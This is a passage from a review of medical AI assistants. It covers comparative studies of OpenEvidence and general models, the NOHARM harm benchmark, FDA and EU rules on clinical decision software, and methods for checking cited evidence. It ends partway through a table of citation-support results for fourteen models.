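No general model had a clearly positive score on any of the five measures. On accuracy, Claude and Gemini were near zero and GPT-5.5 was at −21.1%. GPT-5.5 usually wrote the shorter answer, and when its answer was longer, its score was about zero. But OpenEvidence was still 17.2% ahead on accuracy when its answer was the shorter one, so length does not explain its lead.

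Most of that lead consists of mild preferences. If only verdicts of "much better" count as wins, OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy falls to 9.6%. In comparisons with GPT-5.5, its weakest rival, physicians preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy 45.0% of the time, preferred GPT-5.5 14.7% of the time, and rated the two about equal in the remaining 40%. Physicians took a median of 127 seconds to submit a rating, which is enough time for a specialist to read two answers and notice something she knows to be wrong, but hardly enough to look up much that she doesn't know.

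OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, helped plan the data collection, ran the survey and paid the physicians who graded the answers. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the evaluation, and about half of the graders had OpenEvidence accounts. The researchers have no affiliation with the company. They fixed their statistical analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings. Physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 22.6% compared with 33.8% among account holders, so liking for the brand cannot explain the whole result. The choice of questions could still favour OpenEvidence, because doctors may send it the kinds of question it handles well.

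The result for ease of verification is less solid than the table suggests. When two physicians rated the same pair of answers, their agreement on this quality had a kappa of only 9%. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. It is 0% when raters agree no more than chance predicts and 100% when they always agree. If two physicians agreed 75% of the time and chance alone would produce 72.5%, for example, kappa would be about 9%. On the other four qualities it was between 23% and 38%, which is still modest.

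Kappa can be low simply because most raters choose similar answers, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two physicians' ratings were within one point of each other on the five-point scale in about three-quarters of cases. But physicians may also have understood "easier to verify" differently, and most judged it without seeing a citation. The larger lead among those who did see citations is more relevant to the question, but the style of the citations may have revealed which answer came from OpenEvidence.

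### Severe errors in specialist consultations

Physicians' preferences between two answers don't show whether either is safe. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a benchmark to measure possible harm, and the current version reports tests from May and June 2026. They made 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, including neurology, from written consultations at Stanford in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice about a patient. They then wrote 1,000 variants, ten of each case, by changing details that should not affect the advice.

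For each case, the researchers listed the actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or arranging follow-up. Three physicians independently rated each of the 4,249 actions on a scale from 1 to 9, giving 12,747 ratings. A score of 7 or more means the doctor should take the action, so leaving it out is an error of omission. A score of 3 or less means the doctor should not take it, so recommending it is an error of commission. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it as severe.

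In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma has had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, an immunotherapy drug, and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose, consulting her oncologist and referring her urgently to an allergist. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro advised giving the next infusion more slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction.

The main analysis covered 20 general and medical language models and four medical assistants that retrieve sources. Depending on the system, following the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The researchers also scored an imaginary doctor who does nothing, which could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases. Every system was therefore safer than inaction, but the worst one reduced the rate of potential severe harm by only about a third.

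Omissions, which displayed citations do little to expose, accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors.

The four medical assistants had the lowest rates of severe error, with no statistically significant differences among them. They also had the highest scores on the benchmark's main measure, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which combines precision (*P*), the share of a system's recommendations that were appropriate, with recall (*R*), the share of appropriate actions that it included. Mild, moderate and severe errors carry weights of 1, 8 and 24. For example, a case might have one essential action with a weight of 24 and six minor ones with a weight of 1 each. An answer with only the essential action would then have a recall of 24/30, or 80%, compared with 20% for an answer with only the six minor actions.

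The medical assistants' scores also fell less than the general models' when irrelevant details of a case changed. A doctor's description of a patient always includes some irrelevant details, so this steadiness would be useful in practice.

However, omissions are scored strictly. A language model matches each answer to the list of actions, and often counts an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without any advice. The matching seems sound, since it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The 24.6% figure is the share of selected, difficult cases in which an answer would be dangerous as a complete plan. It does not measure how often such advice injures patients.

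Wu and colleagues also told the physicians to ignore cost when rating harm. Joel Selanikio, a paediatrician, told Spichak that he gets better answers from OpenEvidence than from general models, but that following all its recommendations would be a huge waste of resources. Precision penalises some unnecessary actions, but a benchmark focused on harm to patients will tend to favour assistants that recommend a lot.

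### Why the comparisons disagree

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100 queries to ChatGPT | 620 queries to OpenEvidence | 100 cases based on consultations with specialists |
| Graders | Answer key, three AI models, 12 physicians | 149 physicians | AI grader using physicians' ratings |
| Scoring | Each answer separately | Preference between two answers | Actions included and left out |
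| Ahead | General models | OpenEvidence | Medical assistants |

In the first two studies, the real queries came from the kind of product that performed better. Feng and colleagues suggest that clinicians use ChatGPT and OpenEvidence for different purposes. Adam Rodman, a physician at the Shapiro Center for Research and Education and a co-author of the NOHARM paper, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence and takes tricky cases to a general model.

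The source of the questions cannot be the whole explanation, though, because both studies also used HealthBench. In the *Nature Medicine* study, OpenEvidence trailed every general model on that benchmark. But when physicians in Feng and colleagues' study compared answers to 187 HealthBench questions, they preferred OpenEvidence's, with a win difference of 14.1% on accuracy.

The studies also used different graders. A panel of three AI models graded the HealthBench answers in *Nature Medicine*, while physicians compared the answers in Feng and colleagues' study. When Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude repeat the physicians' comparisons, the models' combined ranking of the four systems barely correlated with the physicians' (−0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the AI graders generally chose the same best system as the physicians,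 so the use of AI graders does not by itself explain why OpenEvidence came first in one study and behind in the other.

Physicians also disagreed with one another in the *Nature Medicine* study. CoderLegion's *When Medical AI Benchmarks Move Faster Than Validation* reports that their agreement on the real queries was only 0.10 to 0.20 on a measure similar to kappa. Random disagreement usually makes differences between systems look smaller without reversing them. A shared preference is more likely to reverse them. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher whom Spichak interviewed, thinks that the fluent, conversational style of general models gave them an advantage when physicians scored whole answers.

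Newer general models do not explain the reversal either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies, beating OpenEvidence in one and losing to it in the other, and the other two general models were newer in the study that OpenEvidence won. OpenEvidence may have improved between the studies. According to Prasad, in *A new paper compares Gemini with Open evidence with ChatGPT*, the *Nature Medicine* tests took place in autumn 2025 and February 2026, whereas Feng and colleagues used the version available on June 15.

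The way researchers accessed the software may also have affected the results. Feng and colleagues connected to OpenEvidence directly, partly because answers copied from its website can be cut off. The company says it had refused the NYU researchers such a connection. When Wu and colleagues tested medical products both by hand and through a direct connection, the results by hand were always worse, although the two sets of tests took place on somewhat different dates.

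Penalising omissions favours systems that list everything by default. When Wu and colleagues instructed the general models to give complete recommendations, the models' scores rose. The same instruction lowered the medical assistants' scores, probably because their makers had already written suitable instructions. The medical assistants stayed ahead as a group, but part of their lead without the instruction came from how their makers had set them up, not from their sources. Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2025) warned in *The evaluation illusion of large language models in medicine* that choices of data, task and metric can make comparisons of medical models misleading, and all three differed here.

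In judging which kind of product gives better advice, the NOHARM result deserves the most weight, because its questions were originally addressed to human specialists and their origin therefore favours neither kind. Together with Feng and colleagues' study, it suggests that the leading medical assistants were somewhat better than general models in mid-2026, at least when doctors typed in their questions without special instructions. Neither study shows that the restricted library was the reason. Testing that would require giving the same model the same instructions and changing only what it may search, as Masanneck and colleagues did on a small scale. Answers can also be improved by having a strong model review other models' advice, which raised general models' scores in Wu and colleagues' study, particularly when the models came from different companies.

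Rankings like these also go out of date quickly. In September, OpenEvidence introduced a model called Darwin. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that, in the company's own tests, Darwin answered all 660 questions correctly on a version of MedQA and outperformed three general models on NOHARM. Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7% on the same MedQA questions, so the test no longer distinguishes between the best systems. Darwin is available only to selected institutions and researchers, and most doctors use a different model, Osler.

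### A better answer and a better decision

Researchers did not measure what clinicians do with an answer in any of the three comparisons. The physicians who graded the answers were not using them to make decisions about a patient. The NOHARM error rates describe what would happen if a doctor did everything the answer recommended and nothing else. An answer that omits a scan gets the same score whether its reader is a neurologist who would have ordered the scan anyway or a doctor who would not.

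An assistant that scores higher could lead to worse decisions if doctors trust it more and so check its answers less carefully. For example, if an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and doctors catch half of its errors, they miss 5 wrong answers in 100. If another is wrong 6% of the time but doctors catch only a tenth of its errors, they miss 5.4. When OpenEvidence published Darwin's results, it acknowledged that the benchmarks test models working alone and that the better standard is whether an answer helps a physician decide. Wu and colleagues included a separate randomised study of physicians in their paper because they could not learn from benchmark scores alone how much of an assistant's advice doctors would use.

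## The legal test of independent review

In the United States, showing evidence can affect whether the FDA regulates an AI assistant. The 21st Century Cures Act, passed in December 2016, removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. One condition is that the maker intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations themselves. Makers of exempt software do not need the FDA clearance or approval that many devices require before they can be sold.

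### Four criteria for exemption

According to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, software must meet all four of these criteria:

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | The software does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory or monitoring equipment |
| 2. Medical information | It displays, analyses or prints information about a patient, or other medical information such as studies and guidelines |
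| 3. Recommendations | It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment |
| 4. Independent review | The maker intends the professional to be able to review the basis for the recommendations independently, and does not intend her to rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient |

It can be hard to tell a pattern from medical information. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory is medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses them is a device.

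The criterion on recommendations excludes software for patients and their carers. The FDA also reads it as excluding software that gives a specific directive or aims to replace the professional's judgement, but accepts software that gives a ranked list of treatment options.

Independent review matters most for assistants that cite sources, because their makers can point to the citations as the basis a clinician can check. The statute's wording is about what the maker intends, so a maker does not have to prove that any clinician has reviewed anything.

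### What the FDA recommends

The FDA issued its previous guidance on these criteria in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, argued that it added conditions that are not in the statute and held back new software. The agency issued a revised version on January 6, 2026, without first seeking public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for changes that were more than minor. Another law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), describes the updates as incremental. The current text is a lightly corrected version from January 29.

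The guidance is not binding, and makers can satisfy the independent-review criterion in other ways. The FDA recommends that they provide:

1. the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
2. the medical information it needs as input, with instructions on how to obtain it and how good the data must be;
3. a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the algorithm, including the data and the results of validation studies, so that a clinician can judge whether they apply to her patients;
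4. with each output, the relevant facts about the patient and anything unknown, such as a missing test result.

The FDA also recommends that users be able to identify and obtain the underlying sources, including the date or version of a guideline. This applies however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The agency warns against information overload and advises makers to prioritize the facts most relevant to the decision. It adds that some makers may need usability tests to find out whether their design meets the criterion.

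Two of the agency's examples show how demanding this can be. In both, software ranks drug treatments using a database of clinical studies, in one case for cancer and in the other for depression. The cancer software qualifies for exemption because it identifies the full study reports, summarises the strength of each study, points out which studies best match the patient and lists the drugs' warnings. The depression software is a device because the user cannot get the full reports or see which studies best match the patient. By that standard, citing a paywalled article may not be enough if the doctor's hospital has no subscription.

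Software that gives only one specific recommendation fails the FDA's criterion on recommendations. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies, the agency does not intend to enforce the requirements for devices, a practice called enforcement discretion. One example is software that recommends a single antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

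The software itself may determine that there is only one option. In another of the FDA's examples, software may present a single diagnosis "when alternative diagnoses are highly improbable". If the software has wrongly dismissed an alternative, the clinician sees no sign that there was another diagnosis to consider.

In 2022, the FDA counted urgency against software under the criterion on recommendations. It now considers urgency under the criterion on independent review, and its correction of January 29 deleted a leftover reference to the old approach. Software for urgent decisions generally remains a device, because failing one criterion is enough to make it one. The FDA now reasons that a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and adds that automation bias increases in such situations.

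### From guideline answers to brain scans

Suppose a neurologist asks an assistant what the guideline recommends for preventing migraine in adults. The assistant works from text, the guideline counts as medical information, and a list of suitable drugs leaves the choice to her. She also has time to read the source. Meeting the independent-review criterion then depends on details such as whether the link leads to the right edition of the guideline. If she describes a particular patient, the assistant should show how the patient's details match the guideline's conditions and which facts are missing.

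Even in this simple case, a clinician cannot review the basis for a statement that the model has added from its training, even if the statements around it have many references. The guidance mentions AI techniques only in passing and does not discuss language models.

The time frame of a risk prediction can decide whether the FDA enforces device requirements. In one FDA example, software estimates a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test, and the agency would not enforce the requirements. If the software used the same data to predict an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA would regulate it as a device. The agency does not give its reason, but a 24-hour warning calls for immediate action and so leaves little time for review.

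Software that reads brain scans is a device, however well it explains its conclusions, because it analyses medical images. One of the FDA's examples is software that distinguishes a stroke caused by a blockage from one caused by bleeding. The guidance also treats analysing an ECG, which records the heart's electrical signals, as analysing a pattern. It does not mention EEGs, but they record the brain's electrical signals continuously from sensors in the same way, so software that looks for seizures in them would almost certainly be a device.

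A written ECG report in which a professional has described an abnormal rhythm counts as medical information, and a neurologist's written EEG report presumably does too. An assistant could therefore summarise such a report and still be exempt.

However, working from text does not exempt software if the decision is urgent. The FDA classes software as a device if it uses a radiologist's written findings in a suspected stroke to indicate whether to start a specific drug or transfer the patient to a major stroke centre. A junior doctor who asks a general assistant whether to give thrombolysis is asking for much the same thing. A maker that wants its assistant to stay exempt therefore has both a legal and a medical reason to make it refer such questions to the stroke team.

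### Possible review and actual review

Software can meet the independent-review criterion even if its users never open a source. If doctors at one hospital check half of an assistant's answers against the sources, and doctors at another check one in fifty, the assistant has the same legal status at both. It would keep that status even if the doctors who checked failed to notice the errors. The exemption is therefore not evidence that clinicians check answers or that checking protects patients.

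One defence of the criterion is that makers need to know which rules apply before a product reaches hospitals. A regulator can assess intended use at that point from the product's design, its labelling and the maker's claims. How much checking actually happens varies with the user and the workload. If legal status depended on it, the same software could be exempt on a quiet ward and a device in a busy emergency department. The US health secretary can also bring a type of exempt software back under device regulation, after a period for comment, on finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

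These are good reasons to start from intended use, but they do not rule out also asking for evidence about behaviour. The FDA already predicts behaviour when it excludes urgent decisions, and much routine use of assistants is hurried too. In its example of exempt software for kidney failure, the agency expects users to have "sufficient time and training" to understand the guidelines. That is reasonable for a kidney specialist, but less so for users of a general assistant, who often ask about fields outside their own. Before selling the product, a maker could test the assumption by showing clinicians answers with known mistakes, under realistic time pressure, and counting how many mistakes they catch. The FDA's remark about usability tests allows this but does not require it.

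Intended use is also harder to define for generative AI than for a program that calculates one risk score. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that, in the FDA's view, a product can be harder to confine to its intended use when questions are open-ended, answers vary, or the model, its instructions or its retrieval methods later change.

### The August 2026 discussion paper

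The FDA raised these problems in its discussion paper of August 18. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. The discussion paper concerns devices but does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices, as Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out. The FDA's proposals would not apply to an assistant that qualifies for the exemption.

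Even software that only supplies information can rank high on the two measures of risk in the FDA's discussion paper, the software's independence and the consequences of a mistake. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives two of the agency's examples. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low risk, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain is high risk.

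The user's expertise may matter too. The FDA asks about software for generalists as opposed to specialists, and about whether users know enough to evaluate an output. It notes that the second consideration appears consistent with the independent-review criterion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If the FDA adopted this approach, giving a surgeon a link to an endocrinology paper might not meet the criterion.

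To evaluate devices before they go on sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled on the way doctors qualify. Nobody tests a doctor on every case she might meet, and nobody can test a language model on every possible question. Makers would instead test the finished product, as configured for users, on up to ten elements. Several correspond to premises of the case for showing evidence:

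- Scope: whether the product keeps to its limits when users try to manipulate it or a long conversation drifts. Refusing too often also counts as a failure.
- Calibration: whether it expresses uncertainty and defers to clinicians when it should. False confidence about contested or outdated information counts as a safety failure.
- Communication: whether users can understand its output, and whether the output encourages automation bias.

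The FDA would then want clinical confirmation, which could take five forms. Makers could run the product on past cases, or use "shadow deployment", in which it runs on live cases without affecting care. They could also test it with actors playing patients, have clinicians judge its output on real cases, or run a prospective study.

Tests on past cases and shadow deployment can measure how often the software is right, but not how often clinicians catch its mistakes, because no clinician uses the output to treat a patient. A prospective study could measure that, but only if researchers recorded what the clinicians checked and changed. The FDA has suggested that not every device would need a prospective study.

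After a product goes on sale, its maker might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of its output and watch for declining performance. The agency asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if monitoring afterwards were stronger. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions for device makers, strongly favours this approach, arguing that a study before sale measures one version of a model on one group of patients, while monitoring can reveal failures that nobody predicted. That is a sound argument for monitoring, particularly when a supplier can change the underlying model. But monitoring finds a failure only after patients have been exposed to it, so it is a poor substitute for prior testing where a single wrong answer could be fatal.

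The FDA has not decided whether its existing legal powers would cover these ideas. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026), concludes that the ideas would almost certainly require changes to the statute. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's digital health centre, told STAT that the goal is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). That could take years. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 but key guidance only years later.

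### Comments on the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because they consider developers best equipped to evaluate them. The groups' position is in tension with the independent-review exemption, which assumes that clinicians can evaluate each recommendation themselves. The American Medical Association has called for risk-based oversight.

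The fullest industry response is the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, which represents device manufacturers and AI developers among other businesses, supports the two measures of risk but wants the FDA to determine first whether a function is a device at all. It also asks for objective criteria with worked examples, because two makers might otherwise classify similar products differently. The Chamber argues that makers would design products around the categories rather than the actual risks if a small difference in classification brought much heavier requirements.

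The Chamber also objects to the term "competency", which could imply that software has general, human-like competence. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information about a patient or recognising when to escalate a case. Their results would be more useful to a hospital than one overall score. However, a general assistant could be used for so many tasks that its makers would still have to choose a sample and argue that the results apply more broadly.

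Congress may redraw the boundary. Bill Cassidy, chairman of the Senate health committee, has released a draft bill that would specify which AI health products fall under the FDA and which under the government's health IT office. It would also let the FDA review software changes on a rolling basis, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). The committee accepted comments until December 1.

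### Human oversight in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has no equivalent exemption for software whose recommendations a professional can review. It requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Under Article 14, makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limitations, interpret their output correctly, and disregard or override it.

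The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it, particularly when the system makes recommendations for human decisions. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The American exemption puts no comparable duty on hospitals.

Even so, Article 14 mainly requires that people be able to oversee the system. It sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, and a doctor who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong dose.

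The duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review).

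## Displayed evidence and how well it supports the answer

An assistant can meet the FDA's recommendation on sources by linking to a whole guideline or to a single sentence in it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the reader's situation and what she intends to do. The usual list of references mainly helps her check that a source exists.

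### From a link to a quotation

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models support clinical answers with quotes. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin (81 mg daily from the 12th week of pregnancy) to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy. An assistant could display the evidence for this claim in several ways.

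| What the doctor sees | What she can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A link to the guideline | That it exists, who issued it and when | Which page, if any, deals with aspirin |
| A reference to a section | The claim, after reading the whole section | Which sentence the claim rests on |
| A verbatim quote | Any detail that is in the quote, at a glance | The text around the quote |
| The quote highlighted in the guideline | The conditions and exceptions nearby | Other passages and other guidelines |
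| A link to the patient's record | Whether she is pregnant, and how far along | Whether the advice suits such a patient |
| A grade of evidence strength | How good the research is, in the software's assessment | Whether the answer reports it correctly |

Confirming that a source exists has some value, because a model that writes references from memory can invent them. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* examined this problem on ten neurocritical care topics. The models in that study could not retrieve documents, so its results do not apply to assistants that link to documents they have fetched.

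Even when a link works, the reader still has to do most of the checking. One of the guidelines that Zhang and colleagues used, on high blood pressure, is 105 journal pages long. Its section on hypertensive emergencies has about 5,400 characters, or roughly 900 words. The models' quotes averaged between 108 and 208 characters, or a line or two.

Short quotes leave out information from the source. The quote attached to the aspirin claim begins "should be counseled about the benefits of low-dose (81 mg/day) aspirin" and goes on to the risk of pre-eclampsia. It omits the starting week. It also omits the subject of the guideline's sentence, so the doctor cannot see which women the recommendation covers. If the software highlights the quote in the full text, she can read the rest of the sentence. Highlighting is easy when the quote is verbatim, because the software only has to find identical text.

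A doctor making a decision about a particular patient also needs to know which of the patient's facts the software used. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) presents VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients qualify for clinical trials. A language model breaks a trial's entry criteria into single conditions and looks for each one in the patient's record. If the record settles a condition, the system marks it "observed" and keeps the evidence. If the record doesn't mention the condition, a rule may supply a default, such as treating an unrecorded diagnosis as absent, and the system marks the condition "imputed". Conditions that neither the record nor a rule settles stay "unresolved". Conventional logic software then works out the decision and the smallest change that would reverse it.

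For the aspirin claim, such labels would show the doctor whether the software had found the week of pregnancy in the notes or assumed it. The logic software applies the rules correctly, but the language model can still misread the record. VERDICT's developers accept this, and argue that a reader who notices something odd can trace it to the original text and correct it.

### Grades of evidence strength

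OpenEvidence launched its evidence-grading feature, EvidenceGrade, on July 10, 2026. The company's founder, Daniel Nadler, explained the method in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. The software first checks whether a question is suitable for grading. Simple definitions and tasks such as summarising are not suitable, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence adds real-time evidence quality grading to AI*. The software then scores all the retrieved papers for quality, certainty and relevance. The model considers study design, the consistency and precision of the results, and how directly the studies apply to the question.

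| Grade | Evidence behind the answer |
|---|---|
| A | The best achievable designs: randomised trials or rigorous systematic reviews, well-conducted prospective cohorts or registries, or current guidelines with strong recommendations |
| B | Appropriate designs with notable limitations, such as modest samples or observational evidence about a treatment |
| C | Narrative reviews, expert opinion, or stronger designs with several serious limitations |
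| D | Case reports, case series, preclinical research or reasoning from mechanisms |
| U | The software cannot assign a grade |

Fierce Healthcare describes a process that ends in one final letter grade for the answer, while TechTarget reports that each paper gets its own. A doctor would learn less from a single grade, because an answer might make four claims, three based on large trials and one on a case report.

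EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, a method for rating evidence that Cochrane, the World Health Organization and most major guidelines use. According to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*, people using the method first define the question, including the patients, the alternatives and the outcomes that matter most, and then estimate the effect on each outcome. The evidence for one treatment can therefore be strong for one outcome and weak for another. With stents for stable angina, reviewers would rate the evidence on chest pain separately from the evidence on heart attacks, but a single letter for the whole answer doesn't show that difference.

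The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* explains that GRADE also separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of a recommendation. A panel can strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for instance when the patient would otherwise probably die. EvidenceGrade's top grade, A, covers current evidence-based guidelines with strong recommendations. Unless the software checks the studies behind such a recommendation, it could give an A to advice based on weak evidence.

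The working group is developing its own automated tool, which has to follow explicit decision rules and keep a human in charge. *AI-enabled GRADE* reports that the group is still evaluating the first version. OpenEvidence's product has to grade answers in real time, without an expert's involvement. The company's best argument for it is that formal reviews cover only a fraction of the questions clinicians ask, so most would otherwise have no grade. In the launch announcement, OpenEvidence (2026) described the feature as a starting point and gave no figures on how often its grades match those of expert reviewers.

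Such figures would be useful because language models can be poor at stating how strong evidence is. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, asked 22 open-weight models to grade clinical claims on a four-level scale. The models' stated grades were no better than chance. A simple classifier applied to their internal activations did better. Its median score was 71.8, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, but it relied largely on how the claims were worded.

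The models tested had at most 70 billion parameters and graded each claim without seeing any papers. OpenEvidence trained the model behind EvidenceGrade for the task and gives it the papers, so this was not a test of EvidenceGrade. The result is a better guide to how a small open model performs when a doctor asks it how well supported a claim is.

Even an accurate evidence grade rates only the research, not how well the answer used it. Trip Database, a medical search service, therefore scores answers from its assistant, AskTrip, for both evidence strength and answer quality. Trip Database's *From GRADE to AskTrip* (2026) gives the example of an answer about salicylic acid that scored 1 for evidence strength because it had almost no direct evidence behind it. The answer scored 3 for quality because it explained the chemistry correctly and acknowledged the missing comparison. The opposite combination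 is more dangerous for patients, because an answer could cite excellent trials and earn an A for evidence but give the wrong dose.

### How researchers measure citations

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) checks whether the model cited the right document, whether it picked the right passage in that document, and whether the passage supports the claim. A model can cite the right document every time and still often pick the wrong passage.

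Zhang and colleagues define their measures for answers in which every claim should come with a quote. They count a sentence as a claim if it makes at least one checkable clinical statement.

- Citation coverage is the share of claims that have a citation.
- Verbatim compliance is the share of citations whose quote really appears in the cited section. Differences in capital letters, punctuation marks and spacing do not matter, and the model may shorten a quote with an ellipsis.
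- Claim support applies to claims with at least one accurate quote. Support is full if the quotes establish every point of the claim and partial if they establish some of them. The quotes can also support nothing in the claim, or contradict it.

The researchers apply these checks to each claim in order. Their "certified claim rate" is the share of all claims that pass every check, meaning that the quote is accurate and fully supports the claim. Software can check a quote's accuracy by matching text, but deciding whether the quote supports the claim takes judgement, and studies make that judgement in different ways.

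Studies differ partly in how they define support. *MedProbeBench* (2026) instructs its automated judge to reject a reference that covers the same disease but contains no evidence for the specific claim. *Comparison of ChatGPT-Generated Patient Information on Testicular Cancer Across Two Assessment Periods* counted a source as partial support if it supported only the broader topic. If an assistant backed a claim about valproate with a paper on preventing migraine that never mentions the drug, the citation would fail under the first rule but earn partial credit under the second.

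Judges also differ over whether a source supports an inference drawn from it. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), two physicians and GPT-5.5 assessed whether sources supported 300 claims, and they agreed on 91.3%. Most disagreements concerned claims that go one step beyond the source. For example, a source advises against a drug if the patient's eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30, and the model concludes that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no change of dose. The physicians accepted 82% of such inferences and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. Doctors ordinarily read sources this way, but the stricter judgement was also reasonable, because a drug that is unsuitable below 30 may need a lower dose at 50, and the quoted source does not give the eGFR above which the full dose is safe.

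The score also depends on whether support is counted by fact or by sentence. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* checks an answer fact by fact and traces each fact to a source passage. If a sentence contains four facts and the quote establishes three, the sentence scores three out of four by this method. Zhang and colleagues count by sentence, so the same sentence would score zero out of one for full support.

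### Fourteen models and four guidelines

Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University selected 74 subsections from four American guidelines, on cardiovascular disease prevention (2019), high blood pressure (2025), cholesterol (2026) and diabetes (2026). They had a language model write three questions from each subsection, 222 in all: one asking for a fact, one describing a patient, and one asking how to discuss the matter with a patient. Two clinical professionals had reviewed 135 questions from an earlier version of the set. One approved all of them, and the other approved 130 and suggested new wording for five.

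To compare how well the models write and quote, the researchers gave all fourteen the same material. One model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, used short summaries to choose the relevant guideline sections for each question. In separate test runs, it found the exact section behind the question about 92% of the time. Each of the fourteen models then had to answer in two or three short sentences, using only those sections, and attach a short verbatim quote to every claim. DeepSeek V4 Flash also judged whether the quotes supported each claim, seeing only the question, the claim and the quotes.

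The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that remained after each stage. The last column adds claims for which the researchers found the missing evidence in the same guideline sections.

| Model | Has a citation | Has an accurate quote | Quotes support at least part | Quotes support all of it | After a search for better quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 98.9 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
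| GPT-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5 | 97.6 | 97.4 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.1 | 66.8 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100.0 | 96.5 | 96.1 | 60.3 | 92.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.5 | 97.9 | 97.9 | 59.2 | 91.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.0 | 94.5 | 93.6 | 36.4 | 86.0 |
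| GLM-5.2 | 92.1 | 90.2 | 88.5 | 36.3 | 81.6 |
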